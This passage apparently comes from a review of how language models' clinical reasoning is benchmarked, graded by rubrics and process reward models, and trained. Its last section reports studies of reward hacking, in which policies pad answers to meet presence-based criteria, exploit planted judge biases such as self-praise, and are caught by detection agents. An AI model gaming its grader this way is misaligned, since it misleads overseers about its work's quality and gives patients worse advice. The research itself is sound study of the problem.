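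Suppose instead that the medication list is missing and the patient will mention the sildenafil only if the model asks about his drugs. A model that recommends nitroglycerin without asking has failed to seek essential information, so the rubric limits its information-seeking score to 2, however many other good questions it asked. It keeps any marks it earned for summarizing the findings it had. If the model asks and the patient doesn't remember, the request counts as adequate. If the program playing the patient wrongly withholds the answer, raters record a simulator error.

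The distinction matters because models do much better when someone else has gathered the evidence. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* tested older models on 104 difficult cases presented in stages. With only the history and physical examination, the best model named the right primary diagnosis in 42.2% of cases. With basic laboratory tests and imaging, the best figure was 55.9%. An answer key would mark more than half of the best model's initial diagnoses wrong, but it wouldn't show how many of them were reasonable given the evidence available at that stage.

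MedR-Bench separates gathering evidence from interpreting it. *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Nature Communications*) draws the benchmark's 1,453 cases, 957 on diagnosis and 496 on treatment, from medical case reports published after July 2024. In the diagnostic cases, the model could request test results in a single round, request them over as many rounds as it liked, or receive them all at once.

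| Model and setting | Share of the recorded tests it asked for | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, one round | 43.61% | 71.79% |
| DeepSeek-R1, unlimited rounds | 40.67% | 76.18% |
| DeepSeek-R1, all results supplied | | 89.76% |
| o3-mini, one round | 38.47% | 64.99% |
| o3-mini, unlimited rounds | 38.22% | 67.19% |

DeepSeek-R1 was 18 points more accurate when it received every test result than when it had one round of questions. An evaluation that supplies the whole record doesn't measure how well a model gathers information. More rounds didn't help the models find more of the relevant tests, and the models often asked again for results they already had. Accuracy did rise slightly with more rounds, which Qiu and colleagues think came from the extra computation as the models reread the results.

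The reference list also has a problem with hindsight. It contains the tests that doctors ordered in a case they later wrote up, and some of those tests may have been unnecessary. A model that rightly skipped an unnecessary test would lose marks.

CLExEval, by Ajmal M. and colleagues, instead removes evidence. Clinicians made five versions of each of 40 rare cases by taking out the most informative clues step by step. GPT-4o-mini's diagnostic accuracy fell from 95.0% to 32.5%. On the barest version, it averaged 0.453 out of 1 for diagnostic precision but 0.881 for communication, so a reader would get little warning from the prose that the diagnosis had become unreliable.

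But the fall in accuracy does not clearly show a failure of reasoning. Without the decisive clues, the original diagnosis may no longer be the most reasonable one, and a physician might miss it too. Marking the answer against the full case judges the model on evidence it was not given. A fairer test would compare the model with physicians who saw the same reduced case, or reward a response that named the missing information.

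### What a response leaves out

MedR-Bench scores written reasoning with three ratios. Efficiency is the share of steps that add something new. Factuality is the share of those useful steps that are correct. Completeness is the share of the reasoning steps in the original case report that also appear in the response.

Suppose a response has ten steps. Two repeat earlier steps, so its efficiency is 8/10. Seven of the remaining eight are correct, so its factuality is 7/8. The response covers three of the five steps in the case report, so its completeness is 3/5. Cutting it down to its three safest statements might raise efficiency and factuality to 1 without improving the reasoning.

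Qiu and colleagues found that the models' factuality was around 90% or higher, but that they often missed critical steps. When recommending tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking reached a factuality of 98.75%, yet its first round of requests included only 43.12% of the tests in the record. A grader that checks only for false statements would rate such a model very highly.

Scoring by the share of steps included treats leaving out a minor detail the same as leaving out a contraindication. Jiang and colleagues give a completeness score of 3 if only supporting steps are missing, 2 if one critical component is missing, and 1 if several are. Key-feature problems go further and score only the critical decisions. Both approaches require someone to decide in advance what is critical.

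Completeness also depends on the quality of the reference. Case reports rarely explain why the doctors chose each test, so Qiu and colleagues couldn't measure completeness for that task. Liu and colleagues used a language model to turn dermatology case reports into step-by-step reasoning. A dermatologist checked 50 cases and found the reasoning clinically sound in 90%, which suggests that about one reference in ten is faulty.

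MedThink-Bench has the opposite weakness to a test of factuality. Its score counts only the expert steps that a response covers, so a false or dangerous addition doesn't lower it directly. A response could cover every step towards a diagnosis of heart attack, recommend nitroglycerin to a patient who shouldn't take it, and still get the full score of 1, unless the experts had listed the contraindication as a step.

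Of 12 models, Google's medical model MedGemma-27B had the highest reasoning score from human experts, at 0.759. It answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 had a lower reasoning score but the highest accuracy, at 69.2%. Zhou, Xie and colleagues treat the reasoning score as the more faithful measure, but a model that covers three-quarters of the steps to the right answer and then usually picks a wrong one is not reasoning well. Explanations may score well for mentioning a lot of relevant medicine, whether or not the model uses it to reach its conclusion.

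A grader that counts what a response mentions can also mistake considering an idea for accepting it. In one case, the MedThink-Bench judge gave credit for a line of reasoning that the model later rejected. CLExEval reports a 68.6% rate of "reasoning-to-output mismatch", in which the right diagnosis appears in the reasoning but not in the final answer. Ajmal M. and colleagues see this as a failure to use knowledge that the model has. That may explain some of the mismatches, but a good differential diagnosis should include conditions that the doctor later rejects, so a mention alone is weak evidence that the model knew the answer.

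Expert steps make an automated judge much better. With them, GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the model it was judging. With only the question, the correct answer and the explanation, the correlations were 0.01 to 0.27. Its average scores for the 12 models were also far too high, at 0.82 to 0.91, compared with the experts' 0.45 to 0.76. The full evaluation took the judge about 52 minutes and cost less than a dollar, compared with some 62 hours of expert time.

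The correlations may be high partly because the human experts apparently checked the explanations against the same written steps. Scores also depend on which model is the judge. Larger models gave one set of explanations average scores of 0.52 to 0.55, while three small Llama models gave the same explanations 0.70 to 0.89.

CLExEval adds evidence that giving a judge the correct diagnosis doesn't make it strict enough. It gave four judge models the case, the rubric and the correct diagnosis, then had them grade up to 142 outputs that physicians had rated as failures. GPT-4o-mini passed 47.9% of them. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small model specialised in medicine, passed all 138 for which it returned a usable score. These are weak judges by current standards, and stronger ones might do better.

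### Harms that a total can't offset

A weighted average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. That is reasonable for clarity and conciseness, but a well-organised explanation should not make up for a fatal drug combination.

An improved version of X that qualifies its diagnosis properly but recommends a contraindicated drug would earn 1 for avoiding harm and 5 for everything else. Its safety score would be (5 + 1)/2 = 3, the average of its scores for handling the emergency correctly and avoiding harm. Jiang and colleagues suggest several optional sets of weights, and the one for diagnostic tasks gives safety 10% of the total, so the response would score 4.8 out of 5.

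Another rater might give the same response a lower total. The rubric gives contraindicated management as an example of a harmful factual error, so this rater could also lower factual accuracy to 1, and could lower completeness to 2 because the contraindication is missing. The total would then fall to 3.81, which is still a respectable score for advice that could kill someone. Jiang and colleagues tell raters to record each error once and to lower a second score only for a separate consequence, but raters could easily disagree about what counts as separate.

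The rubric therefore reports a safety flag separately from the scores. Before seeing any responses, the case authors write down the hazard, the unacceptable action or omission, any time limit, and the acceptable alternatives. For this patient, the entry would be giving nitroglycerin within a day of taking sildenafil, with another form of pain relief as an alternative. X triggers the flag and Y doesn't. A high total score can't cancel the flag. On HealthBench, by contrast, meeting enough positive criteria can offset the points lost for dangerous advice.

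A low safety score prompts raters to check the list of hazards, but it doesn't raise the flag by itself. Relying on the list makes flagging more consistent, but raters can miss hazards that aren't on it. If the case authors forgot to list sildenafil, X would pass unflagged until someone revised the key. Jiang and colleagues warn that a response without a flag isn't necessarily safe.

Rao and colleagues discourage uneven performance in another way, with a score they call PrIME-LLM. They draw a model's accuracy on the five types of question as a five-sided shape and divide its area by the area for perfect accuracy. With accuracies r₁ to r₅ in order around the shape, this works out as

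score = (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁) / 5

A model with an accuracy of 0.8 on every type scores 0.64. A model with perfect accuracy on four types and zero on the fifth has the same average but scores 0.60. The penalty for imbalance is therefore fairly mild, and it depends on the order of the types around the chart, which is arbitrary. A model with 0.5 on two types and 1 on the others scores 0.65 if the two weak types are next to each other on the chart and 0.60 if they aren't.

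On Rao and colleagues' score, which multiplies accuracies together, Grok 4 got 0.78 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.64, while average accuracies for all the models lay between 0.81 and 0.90. Rao and colleagues take the wider spread as a sign that their score reveals differences that accuracy hides. But multiplying accuracies spreads them out anyway, and the two measures ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. Neither measure would isolate a response like X, because its one dangerous recommendation would lose a single mark while the rest of the response earned many.

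### When experts disagree

Clinicians agree fairly well on narrow questions. In the labels Hirosawa and colleagues used, two physicians agreed on 88.9% of the diagnoses (kappa 0.76). Agreement on the quality of reasoning tends to be lower. Jiang and colleagues cite a validation study of a revised ART in which even trained examiners had only fair-to-good reliability. CLExEval reported a better result, an intraclass correlation of 0.802 among its physicians, who had refined the rubric through pilot scoring and calibration.

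MedThink-Bench and the script concordance test handle disagreement among experts differently. MedThink-Bench had two physicians write the steps for each question and a third settle any dispute, so the final list omits the rejected view. The script concordance test gives partial credit for the minority's answer. That seems fairer when the experts disagree because the case is really uncertain, but it also gives credit for a plain mistake if enough of the panel made it.

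Jiang and colleagues instead ask the case authors to list acceptable alternatives, and give raters two ways to withhold a score. "Not applicable" means the case doesn't call for the skill. Resistance to pressure from the user doesn't apply to the chest-pain case, for example, because nobody challenges the model's advice. "Indeterminate" means the skill does apply but the rater can't judge it. If a third response recommended only "the usual drugs for chest pain", a rater couldn't tell whether that included nitroglycerin.

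Raters leave out a part that doesn't apply and average the rest, but they don't do this with an indeterminate part. If they did, the vague response would keep its 5 for handling the emergency and get a perfect safety score, higher than a response that had openly made a small mistake. Under the rubric, that domain and the whole response get no total, and researchers should report how often this happens. A training program needs a number for every rollout, so it couldn't use the rule as it stands.

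Because researchers tend to write a new rubric for each study, their findings are hard to combine. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Agha, Jalil and colleagues, 2026) describes two randomised trials. In one, access to a language model didn't improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, yet the model working alone beat them by 16%. In the other, cardiac specialists preferred assessments made with help from the AI system AMIE in 46.7% of comparisons, and those of cardiologists working alone in 32.7%. The trials used different rubrics and tasks, so they don't show whether the second system reasoned better than the first.

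Agha and colleagues propose a common instrument, REACT-AI, which has 13 parts and describes the behaviour expected at each level. They plan to test it on six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with and without extended reasoning, and to compare the models with physicians and medical students on five urgent-care cases. No model will grade responses from its own family. Results are due in the winter of 2027, so there is still little evidence of this kind on recent models.

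The plan allows automated judges to grade a further 100 cases only if they agree closely enough with human raters. The requirements include a weighted kappa of at least 0.60. When seven clinician-educators used the original REACT tool on 41 simulated scenarios, their own weighted kappa was 0.56.

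## Training on graded clinical reasoning

*Math-Shepherd* labels steps in mathematical solutions by checking their continuations against an answer key. In the chest-pain case, this method would probably reward response X for declaring a heart attack too early, because continuations from that statement would tend to end at the diagnosis in the key. Researchers who train models on clinical reasoning have therefore looked for other evidence of whether a step is sound, including medical guidelines, deliberately planted errors and the patient's later record.

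### Labels without an answer key

*Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) is a process reward model that checks each step of an answer to a clinical question using documents retrieved from medical knowledge bases, including clinical guidelines. It can therefore reject a false claim even if the diagnosis is correct, but only if the search finds the right document. For example, a general guideline on chest pain might support giving nitroglycerin, but only a document about drug interactions would show that nitroglycerin endangers a man who has just taken sildenafil.

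In a few medical tasks, guidelines are precise enough for a program to apply, though few bedside decisions follow such exact rules. *Beyond Outcome Verification* trains models to assess whether the way researchers ran a medical study could have distorted its results. Guidelines for this task define the criteria and how each decision leads to the next, so a program can check every intermediate judgement. Rewarding these judgements gave an F1 score 6.5% higher than rewarding only verified final labels.

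In *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) used errors they had created themselves to train a process-supervised reward model (PRM). The PRM checks notes that a language model writes from doctor-patient conversations. With physicians' advice, they treated each medical problem in a note, and each sentence under it, as a step. They also added a step after each problem for the completeness of that part, and one for the completeness of the whole note. These extra steps let the PRM penalize omissions, which normally leave no text to grade. In one note that left out an MRI scan, the completeness step scored 0.11 out of 1.

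The researchers produced the labels by altering good notes. They replaced some sentences with inaccurate, invented or unhelpfully vague ones written by Gemini Pro 1.5, and deleted other sentences and whole problems. Because they knew what they had changed, they could label every step automatically.

The trained PRM, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, picked the intact note over damaged versions in 79 of 80 cases. It did much worse at choosing the note that physicians preferred from a set of three, succeeding in 45 of 80 cases, compared with 40 for Gemini Pro 1.5 and about 27 for random guessing. Even the 45 slightly overstates the PRM's accuracy, because the researchers reported the version that did best on this same test. Physicians evidently care about more than the kinds of error the researchers planted. The conversations were synthetic, and the researchers used the PRM only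 to select notes, not to train a policy.

### Testing graders on clinical errors

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *MedPRMBench*, a benchmark for models that grade medical reasoning. Each of its 6,500 questions has a correct chain of reasoning and a copy with planted errors. Nine of the 14 error types are adapted from PRMBench: redundancy, circular reasoning, contradictions, false medical facts, overconfidence, ignoring the patient's circumstances, missing prerequisites, distractors and dismissed alternatives. The five new types are a missing safety check, an invented finding, a reversed order of events or causes, an altered number, and too narrow a differential diagnosis. In one altered chain, step 5 includes an invented blood test result and later steps rely on it, but the final diagnosis is still correct.

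Eighty-six physicians reviewed the material. When two physicians independently labelled the same damaged chains, they agreed on 84.7% of the steps (kappa 0.69). But a physician's correction counted only if at least two of three language models supported it, and the team discarded 1,600 candidates whose corrections lacked that support. The benchmark may therefore contain too few of the errors that physicians notice but models miss.

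The main score is the macro-F1 over correct and incorrect steps. The released Med-PRM model scored 56.1%, compared with 75.4% for GPT-5.4, the best of the general models prompted to act as judges. Med-PRM caught more of the incorrect steps than GPT-5.4 did (83.8% versus 79.0%), but its scores imply that it accepted only about 40% of the correct ones.

That result doesn't settle whether Med-PRM would make a poor training reward. The benchmark turns each score into a verdict at a fixed cutoff of 0.5, whereas GRPO only compares scores with one another. The task as described also gives the grader only a question and a chain of reasoning, so Med-PRM may have worked without the retrieved documents it was designed to use.

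Zheng, Wang and colleagues also trained their own PRM, based on Qwen3-8B, on 6,870 further questions with errors planted in the same way. It scored 86.6%, accepting 95.2% of correct steps and catching 75.7% of wrong ones. Most of its lead over the other graders probably comes from training on similar errors. It still detected some types of error far more often than others.

| Planted error | Share of wrong steps detected |
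|---|---|
| Altered number | 97.5% |
| Dismissed alternatives | 96.8% |
| Distractor | 95.5% |
| Missing safety check | 68.8% |
| False medical fact | 67.2% |
| Missing prerequisite | 53.4% |

Two of the three error types detected least well are omissions, like failing to ask a patient with chest pain what drugs he takes. Including training cases with missing safety checks raised detection of that error by 20 points compared with training on the same number of other cases, but false alarms on undamaged reasoning chains also rose by 1.6 points.

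The researchers then tested whether a PRM trained in medicine or mathematics can grade reasoning in the other field. Without further training, their medical PRM scored 55.3 on ProcessBench and 64.3 on PRMBench, beating six of nine mathematical PRMs on each benchmark. The best mathematical PRM scored 62.7 on the medical benchmark and detected only 31.7% of the errors. Zheng, Wang and colleagues conclude that transfer is asymmetric, because mathematical PRMs miss most clinical errors while their medical PRM is competitive in mathematics.

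Their own figures make this conclusion doubtful. On PRMBench, the medical PRM also missed most errors in the unfamiliar field, catching only 24.7%. Transfer also depended heavily on the base model. A Llama model trained on the same medical data scored 87.2% on the medical benchmark, slightly higher than Qwen3-8B, but only 25.2 on ProcessBench. Qwen3-8B may already have had mathematical ability, and the medical training may only have taught it to use that ability for grading.

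Despite its good benchmark score, the PRM also brought only a modest practical benefit. Using its scores to weight a vote among 64 answers to each medical question raised accuracy by 0.24 to 1.10 points over an unweighted vote. Taking the answer with the highest PRM score did worse than the unweighted vote in five of six settings.

### Five dimensions of evidence

*FaithMed*, released in July 2026, uses step grades to train a policy. Its rubric follows the stages of evidence-based medicine, the practice of basing clinical decisions on the best available research. It grades the policy on turning the case into a clear clinical question (Ask), searching for relevant evidence (Acquire), critically judging what it finds (Appraise), applying that evidence to the patient (Apply), and reviewing its reasoning and decision (Assess).

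The researchers and clinicians began with 26 yes-or-no criteria, and a judge applied them to 300 sample responses. A language model merged criteria that nearly always gave the same verdict and rewrote those that seldom applied. The procedure removed any criterion that more than 95% or fewer than 5% of responses met. A medical expert then edited the remaining 15, three for each dimension. Removing criteria that nearly all or very few responses meet makes the rewards more informative, but it could also eliminate one about a rare and dangerous mistake.

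In each turn, the policy writes some reasoning and then either searches a medical library or gives its answer. The turn determines which dimensions apply. The first turn is graded on Ask, a search on Acquire, any turn that follows retrieved documents on Appraise and Apply, and the answer on Assess. For the chest-pain case, this might work as follows:

| Turn | What the policy does | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
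| 1 | Notes the sildenafil and searches for its interaction with nitroglycerin | Ask, Acquire |
| 2 | Reads the results and searches for how long the risk lasts | Acquire, Appraise, Apply |
| 3 | Reads the new results and answers | Appraise, Apply, Assess |

The program then compares each turn with similar turns in other rollouts for the same question. All the first turns form one group. Later turns share a group if the text of the documents they follow is at least 80% similar. For each criterion, the program subtracts the group's average from the turn's score. It then combines the results and normalises them within the group. This avoids the mismatch that arises when SRaR compares steps by number. However, if a search returns documents that no other rollout found, the next turn has no counterpart, so its process advantage is zero.

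The total advantage for a turn is

advantage = outcome advantage + 0.05 × process advantage

The process advantage has too small a weight to reverse the sign of the outcome advantage. With eight rollouts, a right answer has an outcome advantage of at least +0.38 whenever another rollout is wrong. Even a process advantage of −2.65, as in the SRaR example, lowers the total by only 0.13. A lucky guess like answer B to the ball problem would therefore keep its positive advantage, whereas SRaR could make it negative. The process grades determine the direction of the update only when all eight answers are right or all are wrong.

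The researchers trained two small Qwen3 models and tested them on seven medical benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None, with search | 38.6 | 52.5 |
| Outcome reward | 41.0 | 56.5 |
| Outcome and whole-response rubric | 41.5 | 56.8 |
| Outcome and step-level rubric | 47.8 | 61.2 |

Most of the benefit came from assigning the grades to steps, as with SRaR in mathematics. Grouping similar turns helped little when the reward still covered the whole response.

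Training with step grades produced an average gain of 5.8 points over outcome training. The paper's introduction gives 10.8%, which doesn't match its tables. For the larger model, more than half of the gain came from MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. The model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro-Health fell from 66.1% to 63.5%. When the models first learned from DeepSeek-R1's successful responses, the advantage of step grades over outcome training shrank to 1.1 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger one.

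On the rubric itself, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 30.2 to 53.9 for Acquire and from 26.1 to 48.5 for Appraise, but reached only 19.1 for Assess. The wording of the criteria may be part of the reason. One requires the model to name a tempting diagnosis, find the clue against it and revise the diagnosis, so a response that considers the right diagnosis from the start fails.

The researchers also left one dimension at a time out of the smaller model's reward. Leaving out Acquire, Appraise, Apply or Assess lowered the score on that dimension by 8 to 9 points. Leaving out Ask lowered the Ask score by 3.2 points but the Assess score by 4.8, which suggests that a poorly framed question also harms the later stages.

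In one of the paper's case studies, a 12-year-old with leprosy has four skin patches. That number points to the milder form, which is treated with two drugs. The trained policy's response makes this connection and recommends the two drugs, while the untrained policy's response recommends three on the grounds that more antibiotics cover more disease. The researchers picked good responses from the trained policy and poor ones from the untrained policy, so the case studies don't show how often such improvements occur.

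### Turning hospital records into rubrics

All the *FaithMed* benchmarks have answer keys. Decisions during a hospital stay usually don't, but the record shows what happened next. *CLR-voyance*, released in May 2026, uses that later record to write rubrics. It grades the whole response, not individual steps, and builds each training example in several stages:

1. A program arranges the events of one hospital admission in order of time, using MIMIC-IV, a large database of anonymised patient records.
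2. It cuts the record at a random point, usually near the middle. The policy sees only the earlier part, without the diagnosis codes.
3. Another model, Qwen3-32B, reads both parts. It writes a question about diagnosis, treatment, procedures or handling uncertainty, along with a reference answer that at least one later event supports.
4. The same model writes pass-or-fail criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. They cover accuracy, completeness, use of context, communication and following instructions.
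5. A judge marks the policy's response with the reference answer and the supporting later events in view.

The project's researchers used these scores to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO. They then merged the trained model with the original, keeping only the largest weight changes (about 15% of them). On questions from 7,927 new admissions, the original model scored 75.3%, the trained model 78.0% and the merged model 84.9%. GPT-5 scored 77.8%. Rubric training alone therefore brought the small model about level with GPT-5, and merging produced most of its lead.

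The test also favored the trained model, because Qwen3-32B wrote the questions and rubrics and graded the responses in both training and testing. The merged model's responses were nearly three times as long as GPT-5's, and its largest lead was 21 points, on completeness. On MedMCQA, an outside set of multiple-choice questions, the merged model scored 67.0% and GPT-5 scored 88.9%.

The researchers applied the method to a second model, MedGemma-4B. Its score on DDXPlus, a test of naming diagnoses, fell from 37.5% before training to 27.5% in the final version. This result, from the paper's own table, contradicts the paper's claim that both models improved on every outside benchmark.

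### Physicians' edits and preferences

Two orthopaedic surgeons reviewed rubrics for spine cases, and two family doctors reviewed rubrics for cases involving obesity. They could accept, reject, reword, add and reorder criteria. Overall, they rated 89.1% of the criteria relevant. The surgeons reworded 3.4% and added a further 2.7%, while the family doctors did neither. Both groups moved criteria about accuracy and completeness towards the top. The researchers then used the physicians' edits as examples in the prompts for writing rubrics and grading responses.

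The reviewers may have reworded few criteria because the criteria were good, or because they were busy and tended to accept what they saw. When the physicians graded responses with the revised rubrics, the judge matched 76.7% of their verdicts, with a kappa of 0.42. That is moderate agreement on the scale the paper cites, though the paper calls it substantial.

The physicians also compared responses without knowing which model had written them. The surgeons preferred the trained model to GPT-5 in 85.6% of comparisons, but the family doctors in only 48.0%. Their comments help explain the difference. The surgeons valued exhaustive answers because missing something could be negligent, while the family doctors wanted the answer first and fewer tests. A rubric that rewards completeness therefore reflects a preference that not all doctors share.

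Some comments described dangerous faults. The model sometimes proposed new drugs without mentioning those the patient already took, the mistake response X makes with nitroglycerin. It also inferred acute heart problems too readily and recommended aggressive treatment for them.

### Hindsight in the rubric

A rubric written with knowledge of what happened next could reward lucky guesses. *CLR-voyance* therefore requires that the question be answerable from the earlier record and that the criteria not mention later events. The policy receives only a score, not the later record, the reference answer or the rubric. To make the later record a better guide to good care, the researchers excluded patients who died or returned to hospital within two years. They also asked the physicians to flag invalid questions. The physicians flagged none of the 230 cases in the rubric review and found one irrelevant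 question in 1,000 comparisons.

These rules keep future facts out of the policy's input and the wording of the rubric, but hindsight can still affect which criteria the model chooses. Suppose the record of the man with chest pain stops before his second troponin test, and the rubric has three criteria:

- recommends repeating the troponin test (+8)
- explains that nitroglycerin is unsafe after sildenafil (+7)
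- recommends nitroglycerin (−10)

Response Y scores 15/15, or 1. Response X totals −2, which the program raises to 0. Suppose the rubric writer, knowing the final diagnosis, adds "identifies a heart attack as the most likely cause" for +10. Although the new criterion doesn't mention later events, it lowers Y to 15/25, or 0.60, and raises X to 8/25, or 0.32. If X had left out the nitroglycerin, it would score 18/25, or 0.72, and beat Y by guessing the diagnosis with too much confidence.

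The physicians' approval of the questions doesn't rule this out, because a sensible question can have a criterion that favors the eventual answer. A stricter check would be to show physicians only the earlier record and ask whether it justifies each criterion. Another would be to train a second policy on rubrics written without the later record. The paper's training experiments compare GRPO with imitating the reference answers and with different ways of merging, so they don't show how much the later record helped.

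The later record, like the list of tests in MedR-Bench, shows what doctors did, not whether they were right. A patient can recover despite a poor choice of drug. Excluding patients who died or returned makes serious mistakes less likely in the reference answers, but it also removes many of the sickest patients from training. This might be one reason the model gave too little weight to advanced age, as the physicians found.

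### Use in a hospital

A public hospital had used the *CLR-voyance* model for more than six months when the paper appeared. The model drafts the parts of patients' notes that need reasoning, such as the assessment and plan, and clinicians accept or edit the drafts. The researchers report that it has processed 1.03 trillion tokens and produces thousands of notes a day. These figures measure usage, and the paper's main results don't compare patients' health or clinicians' decisions with and without the model.

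The other studies weren't designed to measure such effects. *FaithMed* used medical benchmark questions, *MedPRMBench* used constructed errors, and Wang, Gao and colleagues used synthetic conversations. Yun and colleagues built Med-PRM to answer clinical questions. Even the blinded comparisons in *CLR-voyance* recorded which text physicians preferred but didn't record what they would have done for the patient after reading it.

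The hospital could count how often clinicians change a draft before saving it, but a low rate would be hard to interpret. Clinicians may leave a draft unchanged because it is right or because they had no time to check it.

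## How policies exploit rubrics

A policy trained on rubric scores learns whatever raises the score, whether or not its work improves. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for quality. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward on average. They show that, across all possible policies, an imperfect proxy can meet this standard only if either the proxy or the true reward is constant. Leaving terms out of the reward usually doesn't produce an unhackable proxy. The result doesn't cover how likely training is to find an exploit, which takes experiments to measure.

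### Missing criteria and mistaken judges

A rubric score can be too high because the rubric omits something important or because the judge misapplies a criterion. This answer to the ball problem involves both faults:

"There are 12 ways to choose two balls from five. The second draw is from 4 balls, so the chance of two reds is 3/10. Blue works the same way. Adding the two cases gives 2/5."

A lenient judge might pass the answer on all four criteria. A better judge would fail it on the one about two blues, because the answer never gives the chance as 1/10. But even a perfect judge couldn't mark down the false claim about 12 ways unless the rubric were changed, because no criterion covers it.

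### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two faults separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, with a rubric for each question and one reward for each whole response. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses, but its grades were not used in training.

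At regular checks, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the training judge had begun to pass all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

A rising share doesn't prove that the policy was exploiting the judge more, because a larger share of new passes will come from the judge's ordinary errors once real improvement slows. The weak judge's scores kept climbing after the panel's levelled off, which is better evidence of exploitation. The policy's HealthBench score also peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain (a quarter, according to the paper). The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

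Some of the remaining errors under the strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, may not be errors, because the panel wasn't necessarily right when it rejected the judge's verdicts. On a separate set of expert labels, gpt-oss-120b agreed with medical experts about as well as the panel members did (macro-F1 of 80.2, compared with 79.7 to 80.9).

GPT-5.4 explained each of 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly passed a response on a criterion, and a smaller model sorted the explanations. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, it accepted something the response only implied, like "Blue works the same way". In 29%, it accepted a related but different claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Atomic criteria, which each contain a single requirement, should prevent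 many of the mistakes where the judge accepts a partly met criterion.

### Longer answers with more errors

To test for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare medical responses from before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it did not. The panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show how the responses changed.

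| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average response grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The rubrics favored longer responses because 90.2% of their weight was on presence-based criteria, which reward a response for containing something. Only 8.6% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The policy gained about 13.4 points of reward on the presence-based criteria and lost about 0.2 on the others.

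Presence-based criteria can still check facts. About half the total weight was on specific claims, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. But these criteria don't check the response's other claims. Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher proportion of false claims (−0.01). The policy therefore seems to have made more errors mainly by making more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't establish the cause.

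The size of the reversal also depends on the instructions for judging without a rubric, which told the panel to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. This preference is sensible, but it counts against the trained policy. On HealthBench conversations, the overall rating fell by only 0.24, and the panel without a rubric preferred the untrained policy in 57% of clear comparisons. The researchers link the weaker effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But the policy wasn't trained on those rubrics, so their balance can't explain the smaller drop in ratings made without any rubric.

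### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody can observe true quality, and a judge may have several biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted a known bias. They model the judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise that is unrelated to what the policy writes tends to average out over many rollouts. A bias that adds the same amount to every response cancels when GRPO compares rollouts. Bias is harmful when it depends on something the policy can change, such as its wording. In these terms, reward hacking means that average bias rises while average true quality stays flat or falls.

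The CHERRL environment uses two judges. One gives an ordinary rubric score, which stands in for true quality. The other adds 0.5 if it finds one chosen feature. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself, and a particular format. When the feature is self-praise, a boastful answer with a rubric score of 0.4 gets a total of 0.9 and beats a plain answer that scores 0.8.

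The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench, and the policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings. Exploitation began as early as training step 68 for blessings on HealthBench and as late as step 478 for self-praise on the instruction-following tasks. It generally began earlier when the feature was more common in good responses at the start of training, though six runs are too few to establish a rule.

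The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. Training with a bias towards self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Training with a bias towards particular words or towards blessings raised it only to 44.4 and 43.2, respectively.

A developer with a real judge can't see the bias separately, so Wang and colleagues built a detection agent that reads only the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores. It compares early and late responses, proposes a shortcut that might explain the difference, and narrows down when the shortcut began to spread. The best version's estimate of that onset was off by an average of 20 training steps. Most of the error came from the format run, where the true onset was uncertain and could have been anywhere between steps 301 and 443. Simpler monitors, which examined each point in training separately, missed the hacking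 in three of the six runs. The comparison included only runs with hacking, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

The experiment shows that a policy can find and exploit a bias of this size, but not how large the biases of real judges are.

### Criteria for forbidden content

The most direct way to fix an omission in a rubric is to add a criterion. "Makes no false statement" would penalise the claim about 12 ways, but the judge would then have the harder task of finding any false statement without help. "Doesn't miscount the pairs" is easier to apply but covers only one mistake.

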